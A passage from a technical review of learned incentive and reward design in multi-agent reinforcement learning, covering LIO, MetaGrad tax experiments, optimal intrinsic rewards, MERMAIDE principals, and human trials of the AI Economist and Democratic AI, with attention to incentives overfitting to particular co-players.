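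The designer's network outputs an incentive for each type of action rather than for each agent, so every agent that takes the same action in the same situation is offered the same incentive. This makes the network easier to use with larger groups and prevents it from assigning a particular incentive to a particular agent, although the incentives can still become fitted to the group's habits.

Escape Room has a known best result. With $n$ agents, $m$ of which have to pull the lever, the designer can earn at most about

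$$10(n-m) - m - m(1+\varepsilon),$$

where the last two terms are the cost of pulling the lever and the payments that persuade agents to do it. The small amount $\varepsilon$ is what makes pulling worthwhile. The maximum is about 26 with five agents and two at the lever, and about 40 with ten agents and five at the lever. MetaGrad reached both.

In the two-agent game, the agent at the lever received slightly more than 1 point for most of training. This is enough in principle to persuade a fresh learner with the same cost, unlike the payments in the asymmetric LIO experiment. But it leaves almost no margin, like the payment of 1.1 in the lever game.

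A designer trained by ordinary reinforcement learning did much worse. Only one of eight runs succeeded, and it used the same random seed as the search for the method's settings. The settings had apparently overfit to that seed, so tuning a learning method can cause overfitting even if the method itself does not.

The 2022 paper describes MetaGrad as learning "within a single lifetime", in contrast to methods that repeatedly train agents from scratch. The designer updates its incentives after each policy update, so it works with novices early on and experienced agents later. Once the agents have learned the game, the designer no longer has to teach novices.

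### Taxes in a simulated economy

Yang and colleagues then tested MetaGrad in Gather-Trade-Build, a simulated economy from earlier work on the AI Economist system. Agents with different skills collect wood and stone, trade them, and build houses to earn coins. Each action also costs them labour. Each episode has ten tax periods, and the designer sets tax rates for seven income brackets at the start of each period. The revenue is divided equally among the agents.

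The designer's objective is productivity multiplied by equality, summed over the episode. Productivity is the total number of coins, and equality is 1 when all agents have the same amount and 0 when one agent has everything. With agents that learned from scratch, MetaGrad scored higher on this measure than US federal tax rates or a reimplementation of the AI Economist, which trains its tax planner by ordinary reinforcement learning.

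In a second experiment, the agents followed a curriculum. They first learned in a free market without taxes, and the designer began to set taxes only afterwards. The researchers examined one of these runs at three points:

| Episode | Taxes | Economy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,300 | High for the more skilled agents, leaving incomes almost equal after redistribution | Early peak in welfare |
| 8,900 | Still changing | Productivity near its lowest point |
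| 100,000 | Progressive, with rates for the fairly skilled well below US federal ones | Productivity recovered |

Welfare was highest at the first of these points, even though the agents earned less before redistribution than at episode 100,000. Yang and colleagues explained that taxes do not affect productivity immediately, so the designer could raise welfare quickly by making incomes more equal. The same taxes discouraged agents from earning, and productivity collapsed soon afterwards. It recovered between episodes 25,000 and 100,000, while equality stayed roughly constant.

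For example, suppose welfare is production times equality, and the economy produces 100 coins with an equality of 0.5, for a welfare of 50. A heavy tax raises equality to 0.9, so welfare rises to 90 while the agents are still working as before. Once they learn that work no longer pays, production falls to 40 and welfare to 36. A designer that evaluates the tax after one learning step measures a welfare close to 90, because the agents have barely begun to work less.

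This explanation is reasonable but incomplete. In the published formula, the meta-gradient contains only the effect of taxes on what the agents learn, plus the cost of incentives. It has no term for the direct effect of redistribution on equality, so it is unclear how the designer would have learned to exploit that effect.

The learning rates may have contributed to the collapse. The agents' policy learning rate was about 300 times lower than in the experiment without a curriculum, and the designer's was about 11 times higher, so the taxes could change a lot before the agents responded.

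The search for these settings may also have favoured quick gains. It started with 128 combinations and dropped the worse half after every 500 episodes, leaving one after about 3,500 episodes. A combination that peaked early could win before its later losses appeared.

### Fitting to agents that have not yet responded

The taxes at episode 1,300 suited agents that still behaved as they had in a free market, but not the same agents after several thousand more episodes. This problem has a similar cause to co-player overfitting, since the outer process evaluated the taxes with policies that those taxes were about to change. It does not quite fit the earlier definition, because the agents were the same throughout.

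The experiment does not prove that the early taxes caused the whole decline, because the designer kept changing them. A clearer test would be to freeze the taxes from episode 1,300, let the existing agents keep learning, and check whether productivity still falls. Training a new group under the same frozen taxes would show whether the taxes fail only with agents that first learned in a free market or in general.

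Yang and colleagues' designer updates the incentives before the agents have converged under them. They wrote that the designer would ideally wait for convergence before each update, but that this takes far too many episodes. They also argued that waiting may be unnecessary, because only the final incentives matter and the agents' best response to an intermediate version does not always indicate the best direction for the next change.

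The recovery in the tax experiment partly supports this argument, because the designer corrected its course without waiting for the agents to converge. But welfare dropped suddenly around episode 150,000 in one of the four curriculum runs, so the correction was not fully reliable.

Some evidence also favours waiting. *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF* (2024) compares a meta-gradient designer with one that looks for incentives under which the players' equilibrium gives the designer a high reward. In a randomly generated game with ten states, both did better than no incentive design, and the equilibrium method did best. The game is tiny and, before incentives are added, one player's gain is the other's loss, so the result may not carry over to social dilemmas.

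*Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks* (2026) trains a designer on a whole class of games. Because it evaluates each choice of incentives at the equilibrium of the resulting game, the incentives can't become fitted to half-trained agents. However, they may depend on real recipients reaching the same equilibrium.

### The case for incentives that keep learning

One can object that none of this matters if the incentive function never stops learning. LIO was meant to help agents cooperate while they continually learn together, and MetaGrad was meant to guide a population as it changes. If the partners stay the same, the incentives don't have to generalise to others. It makes sense to stop rewarding a recipient that will pull the lever anyway, and rewards for misses do no harm while nobody misses. If the partner begins to miss, the incentive function gets new evidence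 and can adjust.

*Incentive Design without Hypergradients* (2026) gives this argument a precise form in a simpler setting. Each agent $i$ has a private cost that depends on everyone's actions, and a planner adds an incentive $p_i$ to the agent's marginal cost. If $G_0(x)$ is the vector of the agents' marginal costs at the joint action $x$, the incentive that leads them to the socially best action $x^\dagger$ is

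$$p^\dagger = -G_0(x^\dagger).$$

This incentive value depends on the private costs of the current agents, so it would generally be wrong for a different group. The proposed solution is a rule that keeps adjusting the incentive and eventually reaches the social optimum without information about those costs.

For example, suppose a single agent minimises $\tfrac12(x-a)^2 + px$, and the socially best action is $x = 1$. The agent chooses $x = a - p$. If $a = 0$, the planner must set $p = -1$, a subsidy of 1 per unit. If a new agent has $a = -0.5$, the same subsidy leads it to choose only 0.5, and the right subsidy is 1.5. Although the two agents need different subsidies, a planner can find the right one for either agent with the same rule, by raising the subsidy whenever $x$ is below 1 and lowering it whenever $x$ is above 1, in small enough steps.

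The general result assumes that the social cost is strongly convex and that a unique incentive leads to its minimum. But social dilemmas can have several equilibria, and a neural network can lose distinctions that don't need to be represented when there is only a single number $p$. Continual adjustment is still a reasonable defence when the partners change slowly, mistakes do little harm and the giver can observe how the partners respond.

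### When continued learning is not enough

The defence no longer applies once the incentive function stops learning. If Yang and colleagues had frozen the Harvester's function after 35,000 episodes, it would still have distinguished hits from misses. A version frozen after 40,000 episodes might have rewarded a new partner for misses indefinitely, although both versions worked with the original partner.

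Continued learning also takes time. Training in Cleanup took tens of thousands of episodes, so a partner that stays for only a few would leave before the payments had adapted to it. While the payments adapt, the giver may pay for useless work, or a whole economy may go through a slump like the one around episode 8,900. In a simulation, these problems waste only computing time.

Even with enough time, the giver needs usable information about the new recipient. LIO's meta-gradient passes through the recipient's learning step, so a recipient that has stopped learning provides no gradient. If another owner's agent hides its rewards or uses an unfamiliar learning rule, the giver may have the wrong model of how that agent responds.

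Incentives that have fallen close to zero can be slow to recover. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and Escape Room, the incentive network ends in a sigmoid, which flattens as its output nears zero. When an incentive is at 1% of its cap, the gradient passing through the sigmoid is only about 4% as strong as it is at half the cap. LIO's optimiser rescales its steps, which would offset part of this difference. Yang and colleagues listed the related open question of how to keep the cost term from driving incentives to zero before their effect on learning can be measured.

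A recent experiment shows that LIO can fail even when it keeps learning with the same partners. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) changed the size of the game's rewards during training while leaving the basic dilemma intact. One schedule gradually increased all rewards to five times their original size, and another started at about ten times the original. The games were the Prisoner's Dilemma, Harvest with twelve agents, and Coin with two or four agents. In Coin, collecting any coin earns 1 point, but if the coin has another agent's colour, that agent loses 2.

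LIO coped with every schedule in Coin with four agents, but its cooperation fell significantly in the other games. Altmann and colleagues attributed the drop to learned payments that depend on the absolute size of the rewards. Their method, DRIVE, bases payments on the differences between agents' rewards, so the payments scale with the rewards. It kept or quickly regained cooperation under all the schedules.

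A limit on incentives can make adaptation impossible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player loses 1 point by cooperating, and the original LIO could give an incentive of up to 3 points. If all the game's rewards are ten times larger, the player loses 10 points, which no incentive within the same limit can offset. The same problem would arise in the original game if a new recipient lost more than 3 points by cooperating.

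## Can a reward learned with some learning agents train new ones?

Researchers can also score a reward by how well it trains a long series of agents that each start from scratch, instead of using LIO's joint learning. They have also tested rewards learned this way on types of learner not used to learn them, though the main experiments involve only one learner at a time.

### The optimal reward problem

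Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, asked which reward a designer should give a learning agent in order to maximise some other quantity, which they called fitness. Let $h$ be the history of agent $A$ as it learns in environment $E$ from reward function $r$, and let $F(h)$ be the fitness of that history. The optimal reward function is

$$r_A^* = \arg\max_{r}\; \mathbb{E}_{E}\big[F(h)\big],$$

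where the average runs over a distribution of environments. Fitness plays the part that extrinsic reward plays in the outer problem for social rewards.

The best reward can differ a lot from fitness. In one experiment, Singh and colleagues put food in one corner of a 6 × 6 grid and water in another, and varied the corners from one lifetime to the next. An agent gained a point of fitness for every step on which it was not hungry. Drinking earned no fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. They tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a number to every combination of hunger and thirst. For each function, they simulated lifetimes of 75,000 steps, each starting with an untrained Q-learner.

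The best function gave −0.05 when the agent was hungry and thirsty but only −0.01 when it was just hungry, so it favoured drinking. It produced more fitness than any reward based on hunger alone. Agents penalised too heavily for thirst drank at the expense of eating. The reward encoded the fact that water helps, which was true in every lifetime, and each agent learned where the water was.

This reward is optimal only for agent $A$, and Singh and colleagues described it as adapted to the agent's structure as well as to the environments. A reward that gave zero when the agent was hungry and a positive amount when it was not did very poorly. They suggested that this was because the agents' initial value estimates were close to zero. When ordinary steps earn slightly less than zero, actions the agent has tried look worse than untried ones, so it explores. A reward that is never negative doesn't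 encourage exploration in this way. A learner with other initial estimates might need a different reward, as in the coordination game of Devlin and Kudenko. Singh and colleagues also scored each reward using the learning rate and exploration rate that suited it best, so the best reward's score may not hold for learners with other settings.

*Optimal Rewards for Cooperative Agents* (Liu, Singh and colleagues, 2014) extended the problem to teams with a common objective. Each agent learns its own reward while its teammates learn theirs. The paper points out that the best set of rewards depends on the architectures and algorithms of all the agents, because the rewards make up for the agents' limitations, such as having little time to plan. Replacing a teammate with one that has different limitations could therefore change the best reward for everyone.

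### Learning a reward over many lifetimes

Instead of trying out every candidate, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, used meta-gradients, which allowed them to learn a neural network as the reward. A lifetime in their experiments is one agent's entire training, which consists of many episodes. The objective is

$$J(\eta) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta_0 \sim \Theta,\; \mathcal{T} \sim p(\mathcal{T})}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[G^{\text{life}}\big]\Big].$$

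Here $\theta_0$ is a newly initialised policy from the distribution $\Theta$, $\mathcal{T}$ is a randomly drawn task, and $\tau$ is the history of the lifetime that follows. The lifetime return $G^{\text{life}}$ is the discounted sum of extrinsic reward over that whole history. The agent learns only from the intrinsic reward, which replaces the extrinsic reward during training.

Training repeats these steps:

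1. Draw a task and a new random policy.
2. Let the policy play and take five learning steps on the intrinsic reward.
3. Adjust the reward parameters $\eta$ with a meta-gradient through those five steps.
4. Continue with the same policy until its lifetime ends, then start again with a new task and a new policy.

The meta-gradient is

$$\nabla_\eta J = \mathbb{E}\big[G_t\, \nabla_{\theta_t} \log \pi_{\theta_t}(a_t \mid s_t)\, \nabla_\eta \theta_t\big].$$

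The last factor is how the reward affects the policy's parameters, and the middle factor is how those parameters affect the probability of the chosen action. $G_t$ is the extrinsic return over the rest of the lifetime.

Computing this exactly would mean tracing the reward's influence through every learning step so far, which can be thousands. Zheng and colleagues cut the calculation off after five. To account for later consequences, they trained a second network, the lifetime value function $V_\phi$, to predict the extrinsic return that remains:

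$$G_t \approx r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} r_{t+n} + \gamma^n V_\phi(\tau_{t+n}).$$

In the simplest game, a lifetime lasts up to 500 steps and five learning steps cover only 20 of them, so most of the long-term information has to come from the value function. Yang and colleagues' tax designer seems to have lacked such information when it raised welfare briefly but caused a later slump. To get it from a value function, a designer would have to observe many simulated economies from start to finish.

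That simplest game, Random ABC, is a 5 × 5 room with three objects, and an episode ends when the agent reaches one of them. For each lifetime, A's value is drawn from between −1 and 1, B's from between −0.5 and 0, and C's from between 0 and 0.5. A good strategy is to try A once, try C once, and then keep choosing the better of the two. Trying A earns 0.25 less on average than going to C. But the better of A and C is worth about 0.40 on average, compared with 0.25 for C alone, so the gain makes up for that loss within two further episodes. An objective that counted only the current episode would discourage trying A.

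Agents that learned from the trained reward came close to this strategy. The reward network takes an agent's whole lifetime history as input, so it can encourage the agent to try A, stop once the agent has done so, and then do the same for the next agent. An incentive function like LIO's, which takes only current observations and actions as input, cannot distinguish a novice recipient from an experienced one in this way.

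The number of learners is also much larger than in the experiments on social rewards. Zheng and colleagues ran 64 lifetimes in parallel and updated the reward 200,000 times. In Random ABC, these settings imply roughly half a million newly initialised policies, compared with the population of 50 that Wang and colleagues used. However, the half a million policies all had the same network design and learning algorithm.

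### Tests on new kinds of learner

Zheng and colleagues then used the trained reward in Random ABC to train agents of other kinds. They compared it with two methods that transfer a policy instead of a reward. MAML learns a starting policy that can adapt to a new task in a few learning steps. RL² trains a recurrent policy, whose memory carries information between episodes throughout a lifetime. The paper reports the results only as learning curves, so the table describes them in words.

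| Change to the agent | Agents trained under the learned reward | Transferred policies |
|---|---|---|
| None | Slower start than either, better than MAML in the end, final level similar to RL² | RL² best overall |
| Left and right reversed, up and down reversed | Learned successfully | Both did poorly |
| Four diagonal moves added | Learned successfully | Not applicable |
| Q-learning instead of an actor-critic method | Reward still useful | Not applicable |

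When nothing changed, RL² did better than the learned reward. A transferred policy can already find its way around the room, but an agent that receives only a reward starts by acting randomly and has to learn everything else. Zheng and colleagues described this as the difference between knowing "how" to behave and knowing "what" to aim for. Transferring a policy may therefore be the better choice when the recipients will always be of the same kind.

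The explanation given for the successful transfers is that the network rewards changes in the state, not the agent's actions. If an object lies to the left of the starting point, a reward for reaching it still works when the controls are reversed, but a reward for pressing "left" would send the agent the wrong way. The formal definition of the reward includes past actions in the lifetime history, so it allows the second kind of reward. The transfer suggests that the trained network did not depend much on actions.

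Reversing the controls is a weaker test than it seems. A newly initialised policy has no systematic preference among its four actions. If the reward depends only on states, swapping the action labels gives the new agent an equivalent learning problem, and it should do equally well on average. The transferred policies fail because they have already learned what each label does. Adding diagonal moves is a more informative test because it changes which paths are possible and where random exploration leads.

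Q-learning is the most relevant change for co-player overfitting because it alters how the recipient turns rewards into behaviour. An actor-critic method adjusts the policy directly, using value estimates, whereas Q-learning derives behaviour from value estimates alone. Zheng and colleagues also trained Q-learners on the extrinsic reward without a learned one, which provides the baseline that a test of overfitting needs. But they reported the test with only one other algorithm, in one small game.

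### From new learners to new co-players

All of these experiments used a single agent in a grid world. They show that a frozen reward can train learners it was not fitted to. Concluding that the reward would also work among unfamiliar co-players requires a sizable extrapolation.

If the co-players are frozen, they can be part of the task $\mathcal{T}$, and Zheng and colleagues' objective can stay the same. The designer must draw a new group of co-players for each lifetime, much as Random ABC draws new values for the objects. A reward learned with one fixed group would be like a reward learned with A always worth 1, where nothing in training would favour encouraging the agent to try C. If the co-players learn as well, the task also responds to what the agent does. The closest experiment was a game in which A and C swapped values every 250 episodes. There, the learned reward made the agent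 less committed to its favourite object a few episodes before each swap. This worked because the swaps came on schedule, and we can't expect another learner to change its policy on schedule.

In Cleanup, a reward for a change in state, such as the disappearance of waste, would not have rewarded the missed shots that the Harvester's incentive function came to reward. But with several agents present, the state does not show who caused a change, so an agent standing idle in the river would receive the same reward as the one that cleaned it. Preventing this would require information about individual actions, which would bring back some of the dependence on particular behaviour that a state-based reward avoids.

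### A designer that adapts to the learner

A designer can learn to adjust to each recipient instead of looking for one reward that suits everyone. *MERMAIDE* (Banerjee, Phade and colleagues, 2023) trained a principal to influence learners it had not met. The principal is a designer that changes an agent's rewards, and doing so reduces its own reward. The paper used MAML to find starting parameters for the principal from which a single episode of further training would give good results with each of a set of training agents.

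They began with a one-round game. The agent cooperates or defects, and the principal decides beforehand whether to intervene. The agent's type $u$, a number between 0 and 1, determines its payoffs.

| Agent's choice | Agent's payoff, no intervention | Agent's payoff, intervention | Principal's payoff, no intervention | Principal's payoff, intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | $u$ | $u+1$ | 1 | 0.25 |
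| Defect | $1-u$ | $-u$ | 0 | −0.75 |

This is a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower then chooses what is best for itself. An agent with $u$ below one half cooperates only if the principal intervenes. An agent with $u$ above one half cooperates anyway, so the principal should avoid the intervention cost of 0.75.

When the principal could observe $u$ exactly, the meta-trained principal made the right choice for new agents after one episode of adaptation. A principal trained by ordinary reinforcement learning did not, but it had to start from scratch with each test agent, so the comparison mostly shows that prior training helps. With random noise added to the observed $u$, the meta-trained principal needed far more training to adapt correctly. Mistakes are easy to make when $u$ is near one half. For example, a principal that mistakes an agent with $u = 0.55$ for one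 with $u = 0.45$ pays 0.75 to an agent that would have cooperated without payment.

Banerjee and colleagues also let the same pair play 100 rounds. The agent could not see the interventions and based its choices on the average payoff it had experienced from each action. If the principal intervenes in a fraction $q$ of rounds, cooperating pays $u + q$ on average and defecting pays $1 - u - q$, so cooperation is better once

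$$q > \tfrac12 - u.$$

An agent with $u = 0.3$ therefore needs an intervention in just over 20% of rounds, which leaves the principal with about 0.85 per round. If the agent sees each intervention and responds to it, the principal has to intervene every round and gets 0.25. The two agents have the same preferences and differ only in how they learn, but the best incentives for them are very different.

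### Unseen bandit learners

The main experiments used bandit agents, which repeatedly choose among a fixed set of actions and learn from the rewards. Each agent had ten actions and 200 steps, and the principal's goal was to get it to choose a particular action other than its favourite. At every step, the principal could raise the reward of that action and lower the rewards of all the others by 0.5 or 1, or leave the rewards unchanged. The principal's score was the number of times the agent chose the desired action, minus a penalty for interventions.

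The principal could see the agent's actions but not its rewards or its learning rule, so it used a recurrent network to predict the agent's next action. Banerjee and colleagues trained the network on the training agents and did not update it afterwards. They trained with 15 agents and tested with 10 others that had different rewards and, in many tests, a different tendency to explore.

The learning agents used two rules, UCB and $\varepsilon$-greedy. A UCB agent adds a bonus, scaled by the coefficient $\beta$, to the estimated value of actions it has rarely tried, so it explores mostly at the start. An $\varepsilon$-greedy agent picks a random action with probability $\varepsilon$ at every step, so it explores at the same rate throughout.

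The table shows scores for principals trained on UCB agents with $\beta = 0.17$. In the zero-shot test, the principal interacts with a new agent without further training. In the one-shot test, it first trains for one episode with that agent. The two simpler principals also had this extra episode.

| Principal | Test agents with $\beta = 0.17$ | $\beta = 0.42$ | $\beta = 0.67$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 3 | 8 | 12 |
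| Model of the agent, no meta-learning | 123 | 100 | 75 |
| Meta-learning, no model of the agent | 133 | 107 | 77 |
| MERMAIDE, zero-shot | 148 | 120 | 89 |
| MERMAIDE, one-shot | 154 | 129 | 87 |

MERMAIDE did best in each case, even without the extra episode. That episode added little here, so most of the benefit came from training on a range of agents. It helped more when the principal was trained on very exploratory agents ($\beta = 0.67$) and tested on the least exploratory ones, raising the score from 115 to 132.

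Agents that explore more are harder to influence, so the fall in scores from left to right in the table does not by itself show overfitting. The measure for the reward-by-recipient matrix separates this effect from overfitting. With one-shot adaptation, the principal trained at 0.17 scored 154 with its own kind of agent and 87 with agents at 0.67. The principal trained at 0.67 scored 99 with its own kind and 132 with agents at 0.17. The average is 126.5 for familiar kinds and 109.5 for unfamiliar ones, compared with 7.5 for the same agents without intervention. Changing the kind of agent therefore removes about 14% of the benefit.

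These averages come from three random seeds. Three further seeds gave scores about 10 points lower in many cases, though the share of the benefit lost was again about 14%. Some of MERMAIDE's advantages over the simpler principals are no larger than 10 points, and Banerjee and colleagues did not rerun those principals with the new seeds. For $\varepsilon$-greedy agents, the published scores for the new seeds are 133 at every level of exploration, probably because of a copying error, so they can't be used to check the original results.

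### A change of learning rule

The loss was much larger when the test agents used a different learning rule. The next table shows zero-shot scores on $\varepsilon$-greedy agents for principals trained on UCB agents with $\beta = 0.42$.

| Principal | $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | $\varepsilon = 0.2$ | $\varepsilon = 0.3$ | $\varepsilon = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 3 | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| Model of the agent, no meta-learning | 91 | 62 | 68 | 28 |
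| MERMAIDE | 103 | 67 | 30 | 8 |

With $\varepsilon = 0.4$, MERMAIDE did no better than a principal that never intervenes. With $\varepsilon = 0.3$, it scored 30, well below the simpler principal. It had reached 86 when its training agents were $\varepsilon$-greedy, although those agents explored less ($\varepsilon = 0.1$).

The amount of exploration does not explain this failure, because Banerjee and colleagues matched it across the two rules. Left alone, both UCB agents with $\beta = 0.42$ and $\varepsilon$-greedy agents with $\varepsilon = 0.3$ choose something other than their favourite action about 70 times in 200. They differ in when they explore. UCB agents settle early, so in a separate demonstration with hand-written schedules, 20 interventions at the start influenced them more than 20 spread evenly over the episode. An $\varepsilon$-greedy agent keeps trying other actions and can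 rediscover its old favourite, so the principal has to keep intervening. A principal trained only on UCB agents has little reason to learn this. It may have failed the tests because it intervened too early, but this is an inference, since the paper does not show when it intervened in them.

MERMAIDE did better than the simpler principal in the opposite direction, when trained on $\varepsilon$-greedy agents and tested on UCB agents. Banerjee and colleagues concluded that training on erratic agents prepares a principal for equally or less erratic ones, but not for more erratic ones. They also noted that meta-learning can be expected to provide adaptability only within the distribution of agents used in training. Their agents faced no changing environment and no other agents, so the results do not extend directly to games such as Cleanup.

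### Frozen rewards and adapting designers

The lever game from earlier shows when a frozen reward does better than an adapting designer, and when it does worse. A fixed payment of 1.6 nets the giver 8.4 points a round with every recipient whose cost is 0.5, 1 or 1.5. An adapting giver could start at 0.6 and raise its offer by 0.5 after each refusal. Across these recipients, it loses an average of about 8.6 points to refusals before it finds the right payment, then nets an average of 8.9 a round. On average, it comes out ahead only if the recipient stays for at least 18 rounds. If the recipient's cost is 2.5, the fixed payment never works, while the adapting giver reaches 2.6 after four refusals and nets 7.4 a round from then on.

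A frozen reward suits short encounters with recipients from a known range, and adaptation is worth more when recipients stay longer or fall outside that range. Adaptation can still overfit, because the rule for adapting is also trained on particular learners. MERMAIDE's failure with $\varepsilon$-greedy agents is an example. The one-shot test also assumes that the agent returns to its starting state after the practice episode, which is easy to arrange in a simulation but usually impossible elsewhere.

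Huang, Thoma and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty*, ruled out such resets. Their designer has a set of possible learning rules, one of which describes the real agents, and can simulate all of them. It looks for a strategy $\psi$ that does well on average across the set $\mathcal{F}$:

$$\max_{\psi}\; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{F}|}\sum_{f\in\mathcal{F}} \mathbb{E}\Big[\beta\,(\text{final outcome}) - (\text{total payments})\Big].$$

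Here $\beta$ is the weight on the outcome. The strategy's parameters stay fixed after deployment, but its payments still adapt because it bases each one on everything the agents have done so far, and their reactions reveal which learning rule they use. MERMAIDE's zero-shot principal and the history-dependent reward of Zheng and colleagues work similarly.

Huang and colleagues proved that if some strategy brings the agents sufficiently close to the desired outcome under every rule in the set, then with a large enough $\beta$ the optimal strategy will also bring them close under every rule. The proof does not cover learners whose rule is not in the set. It also assumes that the designer knows the game and can observe the agents' policies, but a giver would normally know much less about somebody else's agents.

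Work from 2025 and 2026 relaxes some of these assumptions. *Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty* (2025) deals with very large populations whose rewards the designer does not know. Its method explores to estimate those rewards and adds a payment that offsets them. Its guarantees include an added term for the estimation error and weaken in proportion to that term. *Learning to Incentivize in Repeated Principal-Agent Problems with Adversarial Agent Arrivals* (2025) considers a principal that faces a sequence of different agents in the worst possible order, so there may be no time to adapt to any of them. Its algorithm reduces the possible incentives to a finite set and learns which to use. It needs to know how each kind of agent best responds, so it can handle new sequences of agents but not new ways of responding. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026)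 studies principals and agents that all learn while they interact in large state spaces.

A recipient that notices how a designer adapts can also refuse offers to get a higher payment. In the lever game, a recipient with a cost of 0.5 gains 0.1 a round by accepting the first offer of 0.6. If it refuses twice, the offer rises to 1.6 and it gains 1.1 a round. Further refusals could raise the offer even more. A frozen payment can't be raised this way. Banerjee and colleagues excluded this behaviour by assuming that agents ignore their influence on the principal, and they left agents that work against the principal's strategy to future research. *Learning to Lead* (2025) addresses the problem for a principal that knows neither the agent's rewards nor its private type. It designs incentives under which a far-sighted agent does best by acting as if only the current round mattered.

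## Do incentives learned with simulated players work on people?

People are held-out co-players, and researchers don't choose how they learn. Three research projects used simulated players to learn an incentive, then tested it on paid volunteers in online games. Overall, the learned incentives did at least about as well as the hand-designed alternatives. The AI Economist simulated people with agents that maximise their own reward, while the other two projects used neural networks that imitate recorded players.

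### Taxes learned with reward maximisers

In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) trained a tax planner together with simulated workers in an early version of the Gather-Trade-Build economy. They compared its taxes with those from the Saez formula, a prominent formula in economics that calculates tax rates from the distribution of incomes and how strongly incomes respond to taxes. With simulated workers, the product of equality and productivity was 16% higher under the planner's taxes than under the Saez taxes.

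The researchers then recruited people in the US through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They changed both the game and the taxes for this trial:

- They removed trading, because people found none of the trading interfaces usable enough.
- Moving and gathering no longer cost any labour, and building a house cost 15 units instead of 10.
- An episode had 3,000 steps instead of 1,000 and lasted five minutes.
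- The screen showed how many more houses would be worth building.
- One fixed schedule replaced the planner, which had set new rates in every tax period. They called it "Camelback", and it taxed middle incomes more heavily than the alternatives did.
- They divided the income thresholds of the tax brackets by three, because people earned less than the simulated workers.

The change to the thresholds is the most relevant to overfitting because the learned schedule depended on absolute incomes, much as LIO's payments depended on the absolute size of rewards in Altmann and colleagues' experiments. Without the change, people would have fallen mostly into the lower brackets. The team kept the learned tax rates, but it picked Camelback from several successful candidates and reported that planners that set taxes more randomly had transferred less well to people. Earlier human results may have influenced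 the choice.

Removing trade may have disadvantaged the learned taxes. In the simulation, less skilled workers sold materials to the most skilled builder, and this trade spread income more widely under the learned taxes than under the Saez taxes.

The participants played in groups of four. Each group played four episodes in random order, one under each tax system: Camelback, the Saez taxes, US federal rates and no taxes. A session took about half an hour and paid $11.26 on average.

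In the first batch, with 58 participants and 51 usable episodes, Camelback did significantly better than no taxes on equality times productivity, and about as well as the other two systems. In the second batch, with 51 participants and 60 usable episodes, the researchers used a welfare measure that gives more weight to poorer players, and Camelback scored significantly higher than all three alternatives. They presented these results as charts with tests at the 5% level, without numerical effect sizes.

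In simulation, the planner that kept adjusting its rates had the 16% advantage over the Saez taxes. The fixed schedule tested with people was only competitive with the Saez taxes, both in simulation and in the trial. The trial therefore doesn't show that the advantage disappeared with people, or measure how much performance was lost in moving from simulated players to people.

The statistics also have weaknesses. Zheng, Trott and colleagues dropped 14 of the 125 episodes because total production was below 1,000 coins, a filter meant to remove episodes with connection problems or inactive players. But production is part of the outcome, so if a tax made people stop working, the filter would have removed its worst episodes. The test for the first batch also treated participants as independent, although four people shared each economy. The test for the second batch compared whole groups, which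 is sounder, but with four episodes per group, the 68 episodes came from only 17 groups.

Unlike the simulated workers, some people also blocked others from reaching resources or trapped them in corners, and production varied widely between episodes. The researchers attributed part of this to the lack of trade.

The journal version, *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022), reports no human trial and states that its conclusions are not meant for the real world. It shows how much the learned taxes depend on the setting. The researchers trained planners in 12 settings that differed in the map, the number of workers, their starting places and the planner's objective. The median distance between two learned schedules was 0.15 within the same setting and 0.57 across different settings. On one map, the tax was higher on either high or low incomes, depending on which workers could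 reach the best resources.

Zheng, Trott and colleagues saw this as evidence that the method adapts well. It also means a schedule learned in one economy is unlikely to be the best for another. The people in the 2020 trial played in an economy with no trade and different labour costs.

### A redistribution rule learned with imitations of people

*Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) used human data from the start. Four players play a game of ten rounds. In every round, one player, the "head", receives 10 coins, and the other three each receive the same amount, between 2 and 10. Players choose how many coins to put into a common fund, which grows by 60%, and a redistribution rule then divides it. If the rule splits the fund equally, a player gets back only 0.4 coins for each coin contributed, so the game is a social dilemma.

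The researchers compared their learned rule with three standard ones. The strict egalitarian rule splits the fund equally. The libertarian rule pays each player 1.6 times their contribution. The liberal egalitarian rule divides the fund in proportion to the fraction of their own coins that each player contributed.

For example, suppose the head gives 5 of its 10 coins and the others each give both of their 2 coins, so the fund grows from 11 to 17.6. The libertarian rule pays the head 8 coins and the others 3.2 each. The liberal egalitarian rule pays the others about 5 each and the head about 2.5, half of what it gave. In an early experiment, head players under this rule contributed less when the others were poorer.

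The learned rule came from a repeated procedure:

1. The researchers collected about 4,000 records of people playing under various rules.
2. They trained neural networks, called virtual players, to predict a person's next contribution from the game so far.
3. They modelled voting, so that a virtual player tended to prefer the rule that paid it more relative to its coins.
4. They used reinforcement learning to find a rule that won as many of these votes as possible against the liberal egalitarian rule.
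5. They tested the rule on new people and used the new data to improve the virtual players.

The resulting rule is close to the liberal egalitarian one, but it returns almost nothing to players who give less than about half their coins.

In the tests, each group played ten rounds under the learned rule and ten under a rival, then voted on which to use in a final paid block. The table includes two more rivals, described below. The intervals are approximate and treat every vote as independent. But players in the same group played the same games, so the true intervals could be up to twice as wide.

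| Rival | Votes | Share for the learned rule | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 776 | 66% | 63–69% |
| Libertarian | 740 | 61% | 57–64% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 1,744 | 55% | 52–57% |
| Rule learned with rational players | 736 | 57% | 54–61% |
| Trained human referees | 244 | 62% | 56–68% |

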